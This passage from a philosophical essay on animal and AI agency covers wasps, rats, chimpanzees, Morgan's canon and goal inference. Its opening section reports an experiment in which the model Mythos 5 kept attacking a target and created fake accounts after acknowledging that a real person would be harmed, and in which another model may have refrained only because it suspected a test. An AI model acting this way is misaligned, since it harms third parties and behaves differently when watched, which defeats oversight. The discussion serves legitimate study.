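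They think this supports the idea that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion one needs shapes the reasons one finds. The errors may also have all pointed the same way for a less damning reason. Most targets in a model's hacking exercises are simulated, so a model might start with a strong presumption that the next one is too. But this can't fully explain the errors, because the model dropped the presumption when the researchers asked it direct questions.

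Mythos 5's answers changed appropriately as evidence accumulated, which suggests that it has something like the responsiveness to reasons that rational agency requires. Its conduct, however, suggests that the revised judgement had little influence on what it did in the middle of a long task. People also sometimes act against their judgement. Someone who smokes while believing that smoking kills is still a rational agent, because having a capacity doesn't mean always using it. But if a judgement changed only what an agent said about its actions, and never the actions themselves, there would be little reason to call it a belief that guides the agent.

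Mythos 5 is a less extreme case, since the explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. It could use the summary to control its behaviour, but it failed to get from "this is a real person" to "so I should stop" without someone else supplying the conclusion. GPT-4o had a similar difficulty with the mouldy crisps, and a reminder largely fixed it. It would be useful to know whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had to state, immediately before each step, who would be harmed. The existing evidence is not encouraging, because the models that attacked had explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of their attacks, depending on the model.

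The experiment has some weaknesses. Mythos 5 received simulated responses after resuming the task, and it may have noticed something artificial about them. If so, it would have been right to think that nobody was in danger. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often. The gap also depends on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would cause real harm, but only three showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

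The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. This may reflect better judgement, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be undergoing a test of its behaviour. The result doesn't show whether it refrained because the act is wrong or because someone might be watching. These motives would lead to different behaviour only when the model was confident that nobody was watching.

### Whether language models have beliefs and goals

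In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that no current AI system is an agent in any sense that would apply to a bacterium. He says that living things constantly make their own parts, so they have a goal that nobody gave them, which is to stay alive. An algorithm's goals, even ones as general as "complete this text", always come from someone else. It can therefore act only on behalf of an agent, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf. Jaeger adds that a language model's symbols relate only to one another, so they have no meaning about the world outside.

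Jaeger identifies a real difference in where goals come from. But a soldier may fight for a goal that someone else chose and still have beliefs about the enemy and intentions about what to do next. Chai and Railton agree that people set most of the end goals of today's AI agents, while the systems form their own plans and intermediate goals. They deny that this division is essential to agency. Mythos 5 fits their description, since the testers gave it its task, but it came up with the fake accounts itself. Jaeger's bacterium, by contrast, has natural agency without any cognition or intention. So natural agency is different from intentional agency, and a system might have either one without the other.

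Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They require an agent to interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction and adapt through experience. In their view, AI systems only appear to pursue goals, because they optimise whatever their designers specified and can't change themselves in response to new situations. They also deny that such systems have full autonomy, which requires the ability to examine and change one's own values. If a model writes "I respect myself", it doesn't follow that the model has self-respect.

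The second of these claims is more convincing than the first. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. But such people clearly have beliefs, desires and intentions, even if they may lack the ability to examine them critically. The comparison therefore supports the claim that language models are not rational agents, but leaves open whether they are intentional ones. And a model that switches to another method of attack after one fails is adapting in some sense, even if its underlying network stays the same.

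On the other side, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models meet at least some of the conditions for having beliefs and desires. One of the two questions they consider is whether a model has inner representations of the world. The main philosophical theories of representation appeal to the information a state carries, its causes, its structure or its function. Goldstein and Levinstein use research on the insides of models to argue that language models satisfy important conditions of each theory. If they are right, Jaeger's claim that the symbols relate only to one another is false.

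The other part is whether a model has stable dispositions to act, as something with desires should. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on this inconclusive. The experiments with Mythos 5 are relevant but don't settle it. The model's disposition to attack was stable, since it persisted through 16 pieces of contrary evidence. But the best prediction of its behaviour would combine a desire to finish the task with either a belief that the maintainer was simulated or indifference to the harm, and that belief doesn't fit the model's answers. An interpretationist could ascribe indifference, or say that the model has no settled belief about whether the maintainer was simulated.

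Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that sophisticated language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observable fact that these models answer questions and make suggestions. They then rely on ordinary links between mental capacities: answering a question involves knowing something, knowing it involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They think it is a mistake to start from a low-level description such as "it only predicts the next word", because a low-level description of a brain would make human thought look equally impossible.

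Cappelen and Dever's objection to "it only predicts the next word" is sound, since a process described that way could still include reasoning. But the mimicry argument challenges their starting point. A doll that says "hello" has not greeted anyone, and Schwitzgebel and Pober would say that we need a further reason to think a model's output is an answer in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model's answers, unlike the doll's greeting, fit an unlimited range of new questions and are often right. This is a good reason to think that something in the model keeps track of the facts.

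The links between statements, beliefs and actions are less reliable in a language model than in a person. We infer what people believe from what they say, and what they will do from what they believe, because in people these usually go together. Mythos 5 said that its target was real and that an attack would do harm, but it attacked as often as before. Someone who inferred its beliefs from its answers would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

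## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, a system did something that people usually do by thinking, and someone proposed an explanation that required less thought. The last column of the table gives the level that the evidence supports so far, and further evidence could raise it.

| Case | Behaviour | Level it suggests | Deflationary explanation | Evidence that bore on the choice | Level supported |
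|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digger wasp | Goes down her burrow alone before pulling in prey | Intentional | Each stage of a routine triggers the next | Up to forty repeated visits when Fabre moved the prey; an empty burrow that a wasp sealed | Minimal |
| Slime mould | Connects two blocks of food by the shortest route | Intentional, with planning | Tubes widen with flow and shrink without it | A model of the flow; mistakes between routes of similar length | Minimal |
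| Rats | Press a lever for food | Intentional | Habit | Less pressing once the food disgusted them or came free | Intentional in some conditions, habit in others |
| Chimpanzees | Take food that a rival cannot see; drop a discredited clue | Rational | Rules about lines of gaze; an updated model of the boxes | Barriers they had looked through themselves; selective changes of mind | Intentional, with signs of one part of rational agency; mindreading disputed |
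| Conversation machine | Replies sensibly for an hour | Rational | It looks up stored replies | Block's description of how it works | Neither intentional nor rational, unless interpretationism is true |
| Game-playing networks | Avoid irreversible mistakes and sacrifice pieces | Intentional, with planning | Rules of thumb | Plans that researchers read inside a network and then changed | Minimal, with planning |
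| Language models | Pass false-belief tests; recognise that an attack would do harm | Rational | Imitation of human text | Altered stories; actions that did not fit the models' answers | Minimal when they act as agents; intentional agency disputed |

The evidence placed the wasp and the slime mould at a lower level of agency than their behaviour suggested, but it showed that the rats and the Sokoban network relied on more than habits and rules of thumb. Researchers remain divided over chimpanzees and language models. The conversation machine differs from the other cases because Block stipulated how it works, so the only dispute is whether such a mechanism could amount to thinking.

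### Why impressive behaviour can be uninformative

Let H be the hypothesis that a rat presses a lever because it wants the food, and L the hypothesis that it presses out of habit. Suppose that exactly one of them is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after some result E is

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) Pr(H) / [Pr(E | H) Pr(H) + Pr(E | L) Pr(L)]

Suppose that H starts with a probability of 0.2. A hungry, practised rat will probably press steadily on either hypothesis, so let the probability of steady pressing be 0.9 on both. The rule then gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), which is 0.2 again, so watching the rat press has told us nothing. The devaluation test does better because a rat that wants the food should press less once the food disgusts it, and a rat with a habit should not:

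| Result | Probability if H is true | Probability if L is true | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses steadily in training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Presses less after devaluation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Presses as much after devaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The formula does not include how impressive the behaviour is, which people tend to judge by how unlikely it would be by luck. The comparison that matters is with the best rival explanation. A slime mould would rarely find the shortest route by luck, but the rival explanation, feedback between flow and tube thickness, makes that result likely.

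The calculation also needs a definite rival. Sceptical accounts of chimpanzees and language models are often families of possible rules. Suppose eight rules share the 0.8 equally, and one gives an experiment's result a probability of 0.9 while the other seven give it 0.1. The family then gives the result a probability of 0.2, and observing it raises H from 0.2 to 0.53. If the sceptic instead waits for the result, picks the rule that fits and gives that rule the whole 0.8, H stays at 0.2. Halina criticises this move as drawing the target around the holes. When the rules share the 0.8 equally, however, the successful rule also rises, from 0.1 to 0.26, so it deserves an experiment of its own.

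### Disturbance, errors, inspection and origin

Disturbing a system means changing its situation so that the rival accounts predict different things. This needs no access to the system's internal workings, and it produced most of the evidence about the wasp, the rats and the chimpanzees. It works best when only one thing changes, as when Adams and Dickinson changed what a pellet was worth to a rat while keeping the lever out of reach. Fabre's test was less clean because moving the cricket may also have given the wasp a reason to check her burrow again. Language models add a difficulty that wasps don't, because they may recognise the disturbance as a test.

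Errors help tell systems apart, because systems that get everything right look alike. The slime mould's confusion between routes of nearly equal length fits the flow model, and the Sokoban network's seemingly pointless circles led researchers to discover that it was gaining time to compute. But an error may reflect how harmful different mistakes are rather than what the system can represent. Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* gives the example of a subordinate animal that has to judge whether a dominant one is angry. Suppose staying near an angry dominant does the subordinate 100 times as much harm as running from a calm one. The subordinate should then run whenever the chance of anger is above 1 in 101, even though nearly all its flights may be unnecessary. An observer who counted the false alarms would conclude that it was very bad at recognising anger.

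Whether the same individuals make errors on different tasks may also be informative. In *Ockham's Razors*, Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzees two of Alicia Melis's tests in quick succession. In one, they can steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. Suppose 80 per cent choose the opaque tunnel and 80 per cent the quiet trapdoor. If unrelated rules produce these choices, about 64 per cent of the chimpanzees should make both and 4 per cent neither. If a single belief about what the competitor will notice produces both, the same individuals should tend to succeed or fail at both tests.

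Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a behaviour reader could also connect the two tasks. It might have learned that it keeps its food when it goes undetected, with "detection" understood as no more mental than litmus paper's response to acid. A correlation between performance on the two tasks would therefore be evidence of a unifying idea, but not of an idea about minds. Even the evidence for a unifying idea might be weak, since a more attentive chimpanzee could do better at both tasks without having one.

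Inspection gave the best evidence in the seven cases, because researchers could change a plan inside the Sokoban network and watch its moves change. For rats, the nearest equivalent is silencing a whole brain region, which is much cruder. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that inspection can also mislead, because researchers may project human concepts onto features that a network barely uses. Even complete knowledge of a mechanism does not end every dispute, as Block's machine shows.

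A system's origin bears on the question less directly, by affecting how probable each account is to begin with and how probable the behaviour would be if the lower account were true. Imitation is therefore a serious rival explanation for a language model's answers but not for the Sokoban network's plans. Origin alone still leaves much undetermined, since only one of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 attacked, although both came from Anthropic.

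### Morgan's canon

When the evidence fits both accounts, investigators still have to decide what to believe. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. For example, he disputed the claim that a dog that opens a gate with its nose understands how the latch works. The dog may have lifted the latch by accident and repeated the movement because the gate opened.

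Morgan argued from evolution. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025), he assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If trial and error already gets dogs through every gate, understanding latches would bring them no advantage, so we should not expect it to have evolved. Philosophers have mostly considered the argument fatally flawed, and Sober had said in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that it fails. Clatterbuck and Sober now think the argument is good given Morgan's assumptions, though their main aim is not to defend it or the canon.

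The assumptions are hard to satisfy. An understanding of causes might have evolved because it helped animals find food, and animals could then have used it to open gates. So a lower faculty would have to explain everything that the higher faculty might have helped with, not just the one action in an experiment. The lower process may also need more resources, as with Block's table, which works without understanding but would be too large to fit in the universe.

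In the second edition of his book, Morgan added that the canon does not rule out higher faculties where there is independent evidence that the animal has them. *Morgan's ghosts*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, reports that Morgan himself marvelled at a digger wasp that used a small pebble as a hammer.

Later writers have made the canon into several different rules. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four:

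- The prohibitive canon forbids any explanation of animal behaviour by mental states. Some behaviourists read Morgan this way.
- The conservative canon tells researchers to accept the lowest explanation that fits the data, at least provisionally.
- The restraining canon tells them not to accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but allows them to suspend judgement.
- The cautionary canon only reminds students of past mistakes, such as the belief that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic.

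Fitzpatrick objects that the prohibitive canon assumes an answer to whether animals have mental states, which is a question for research. Under the conservative canon, researchers must accept a conclusion because the data fail to distinguish it from its rival. If the worry is that people credit animals with too much on too little evidence, researchers could remain neutral instead. The restraining canon allows this, but it guards only against crediting animals with too much. Psychologists once made the opposite mistake when they assumed, without enough evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour.

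Fitzpatrick would replace all of these with a principle called evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse an explanation unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether lower or higher. We can then say that a routine explains why the wasp seals an empty burrow, because she is more likely to do this if she is following a routine than if she understands what sealing is for. But the mere possibility that chimpanzees only track lines of gaze is not enough to conclude that they do, so we should leave that question open.

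A default can also affect which experiments people do. Karl von Frisch spent decades gathering evidence that honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, he could have accepted a lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had, he might never have discovered the dance language. This is a good reason not to treat the lower explanation as settled, although a researcher can provisionally accept a hypothesis and still try to refute it.

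### Whether lower explanations are more probable or simpler

Defenders of the canon reply that lower processes are more common in nature, so they are more probable before any experiment. Sober considers an apparently simpler argument: an animal with thoughts about minds must also have thoughts about other things, so it can never be more probable that an animal has the former than that it has the latter. But in the same way, a basket is always at least as likely to contain one or more apples as two or more. That is true whatever we find in the basket, so it is no reason to bet on exactly one apple rather than two.

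The canon needs the stronger claim that an animal is more likely to have *only* the lower faculty than to have both. Sober thinks this claim requires evidence, just as we would need evidence to say that a basket is more likely to contain exactly one apple than exactly two. A count of how many species have each faculty would be one kind of evidence, but nobody has such a count. Fitzpatrick adds that the answer should vary between species. Thinking about one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain, but a close relative of humans is much more likely to be capable of it. So a starting probability that is reasonable for one species doesn't support a general rule.

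Others defend the canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Morgan did not defend it this way, because he thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the one we would give for a person's. In the dispute over whether chimpanzees read minds, both sides claim simplicity. As Andrews explains, supporters of mindreading say a single understanding of seeing replaces a separate rule for each experiment. Povinelli and Vonk say a behaviour reader needs one fewer step between what it observes and what it does.

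Sober looks for a more exact idea of simplicity in statistics. The Akaike information criterion scores a model by

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, or parameters, in the model. Extra parameters always allow a model to fit existing data at least as well, but they may fit accidents that will not recur. The score estimates how well the model would predict new data.

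Sober imagines a chimpanzee that can deliver food to itself, a neighbour, both or neither, with equal effort. It chooses both 49 per cent of the time, only itself 46 per cent, only the neighbour 3 per cent and neither 2 per cent. In a selfish model, the neighbour's food makes no difference to the chimpanzee's choices. A model in which the chimpanzee cares about both itself and the neighbour, and the two motives can interact, fits the figures perfectly but has two more parameters.

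If the percentages come from 100 choices, the first term in the score (using natural logarithms) is only 0.15 higher for the complex model. This is less than the extra penalty of 2, so the selfish model scores better. With 10,000 choices in the same proportions, the difference in fit is 14.8, and the complex model scores better. The method therefore penalizes complexity, but a better fit can outweigh the penalty when there is enough data.

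The method does not favour lower faculties as such. A model that gives a chimpanzee separate rules for eyes, heads, barriers and tunnels might need more parameters than one that gives it a single idea of seeing, although a single idea of line of gaze would remove that difference. The score estimates how accurately a model predicts, not whether the model is true. Sober points out that a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one, so a good score would not show which process occurs in the chimpanzee.

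An explanation can also be simpler because it requires fewer evolutionary changes. Sober's argument from common ancestry can favour the *higher* explanation for chimpanzees, because one mechanism shared with humans may require fewer changes than two separate ones.

However, the number of changes depends on how the two mechanisms are related. Povinelli and Vonk hold that mindreading is built on top of behaviour reading, as Andrews explains in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. If so, both abilities may have evolved before humans and chimpanzees separated, or mindreading may have evolved afterwards in the human line. Each history involves two changes, so counting changes does not favour either. Close relatives still tend to resemble each other, which is some reason to expect chimpanzees to share our abilities.

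### Denying cognition because it is not human-like

Morgan's canon protects against crediting animals with too much, but not against setting the standard too high. Buckner calls one way of doing this "anthropofabulation", which means assuming that a capacity must take its human form while exaggerating what humans usually do. A critic may then deny that chimpanzees have a theory of mind because they do not reason about mental states in a fully general way, although people seldom do so either.

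Buckner finds this mistake in Povinelli's work. Povinelli requires an ability to represent mental states across very different situations, but has conceded that people usually do not rely on it in everyday life. Andrews similarly argues that people often predict behaviour without thinking about beliefs. Someone invited to dinner by a pious family may expect a prayer before the meal just from knowing what pious people do. Andrews suggests that we attribute beliefs mainly to *explain* behaviour, especially when it surprises us. Andrews therefore proposes that experimenters test whether chimpanzees look for explanations when another animal behaves oddly.

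As a corrective, Buckner recommends a principle from David Hume: if humans and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it by the same hypothesis in both. Buckner adds that we should not assume in advance which operations they share, but should apply the same standard of evidence to both. By that standard, many comparisons have been unfair. Christophe Boesch found that experimenters had often compared captive chimpanzees with free-living people, or tested children with a parent nearby and apes without one. The children also usually dealt with their own species, while the apes dealt with humans.

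A sceptic could reply that the human ability is worth studying even if people use it only occasionally. Buckner agrees, but denies that it is the only ability that deserves the name. The dispute is therefore partly about definition, though the definition affects which experiments seem relevant.

Millière and Rathkopf describe similar errors in research on language models. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to succeed in ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of anxiety. Researchers often consider the first kind of explanation when a language model succeeds but forget the second kind when it fails. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for this failure to consider obstacles that are separate from the competence being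 tested.

One such obstacle is the form of the question. Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". To say which sentence is better, a model must judge grammar as well as be sensitive to it. Models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. In one study, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples to compensate, they did as well as people or better.

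A model may also need more time to compute. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The earlier answer would have been poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

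A single network can even contain two competing processes. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network formed a general method for the sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until later in training. Inspecting the network was valuable because its answers to new sums in the meantime made it look as if it hadn't learned the general method.

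However, the appeal to hidden competence can be abused. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which those models did badly. This may be right, but if a defender can always blame a failure on something else, no evidence can count against the defence. The same problem arises when a sceptic can always add another rule. The defence becomes informative when defenders use it to make a prediction, for example that a model will solve the same puzzles once it has a tool for counting.

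Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", which dismisses a successful method because humans use a different one. A network that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition, even if no schoolchild adds that way. A table of memorised sums isn't competent, because it can't answer a sum it doesn't contain. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A system could therefore lack strong equivalence with a person and still have the same ability.

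This standard suits addition, where the aim is to add any numbers correctly. It is less clearly suited to belief or desire, since people disagree about whether a general and flexible method is enough for those. Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting the search with human abilities and revising the categories as researchers learn more about the mechanisms. The resulting categories may fit language models better than the ones psychologists developed for people.

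### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

Even complete knowledge of behaviour may leave an agent's goals open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. The difficulty that Moore identified, of reaching such knowledge by a finite test, therefore does not arise. The observer wants to divide the policy into a reward function R, which says how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. A pair fits the policy π if

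p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So if we put no limit on how irrational an agent can be, its behaviour is compatible with its wanting anything.

Take a rat that can press a lever or leave it alone, and presses. At least three agents would do the same:

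| Agent | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | How it chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Presses |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Presses |
| Agent with no goal | 0 | 0 | Presses whatever the values are | Presses |

The maximiser gets what it values, while the minimiser always does what it values least. The same construction works for a whole policy. If we assign a value of 1 to the action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, a maximiser of those values follows the policy exactly, as does a minimiser of their negatives.

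A devaluation test does not distinguish the three agents, because the policy already includes what the rat would do after an illness, and all three match it there too. The test works for psychologists because they compare narrower hypotheses. They assume that a rat that wants food will act to get it, and that a habit will not change until the rat experiences its results again. The world-model theorem also avoids the problem, because it assumes the observer already knows the agent's goals.

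Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange agents, because their pairs of planner and reward function are always among the simplest that fit the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any pair that fits the policy, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can then turn the policy into any of the strange pairs. So if the simplest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, each strange pair takes at most 10,100.

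Reversing the signs of the values and the planner also takes very little code. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as complex as one in which they want the exact opposite and are systematically bad at getting it, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is usually more complex than the strange ones, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their preferences would have to separate this influence from what the chocolate was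 really worth to them.

In physics, it would hardly matter if two theories made all the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Either theory would work for calculating an orbit. But two accounts of a person's goals can predict the same behaviour and still imply different ways to help. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may want the coffee, or they may want to quit but keep failing. An AI system would bring them more coffee if it acted on the first account, and help them cut down if it acted on the second.

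People infer one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that we did not get all of these from observation. They call them normative assumptions. A biologist might assume that a wasp's goals are whatever helped her ancestors reproduce, which makes storing crickets a goal and pulling them in backwards a mistake. That assumption does not work for people, who often want things that don't help them reproduce.

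Looking inside an agent could provide some of the missing evidence, since it might show that the agent with no goal never calculates any values. The maximiser and the minimiser are harder to tell apart, because a programmer could reverse the sign of every value, replace "highest" with "lowest" and leave the program doing essentially the same thing. A functionalist could reasonably say that these are two descriptions of one agent, and that the state that leads it to press the lever is a desire to press it, whichever sign the programmer chose. That answer relies on an assumption about what a desire is, which can't be established by observing the lever.
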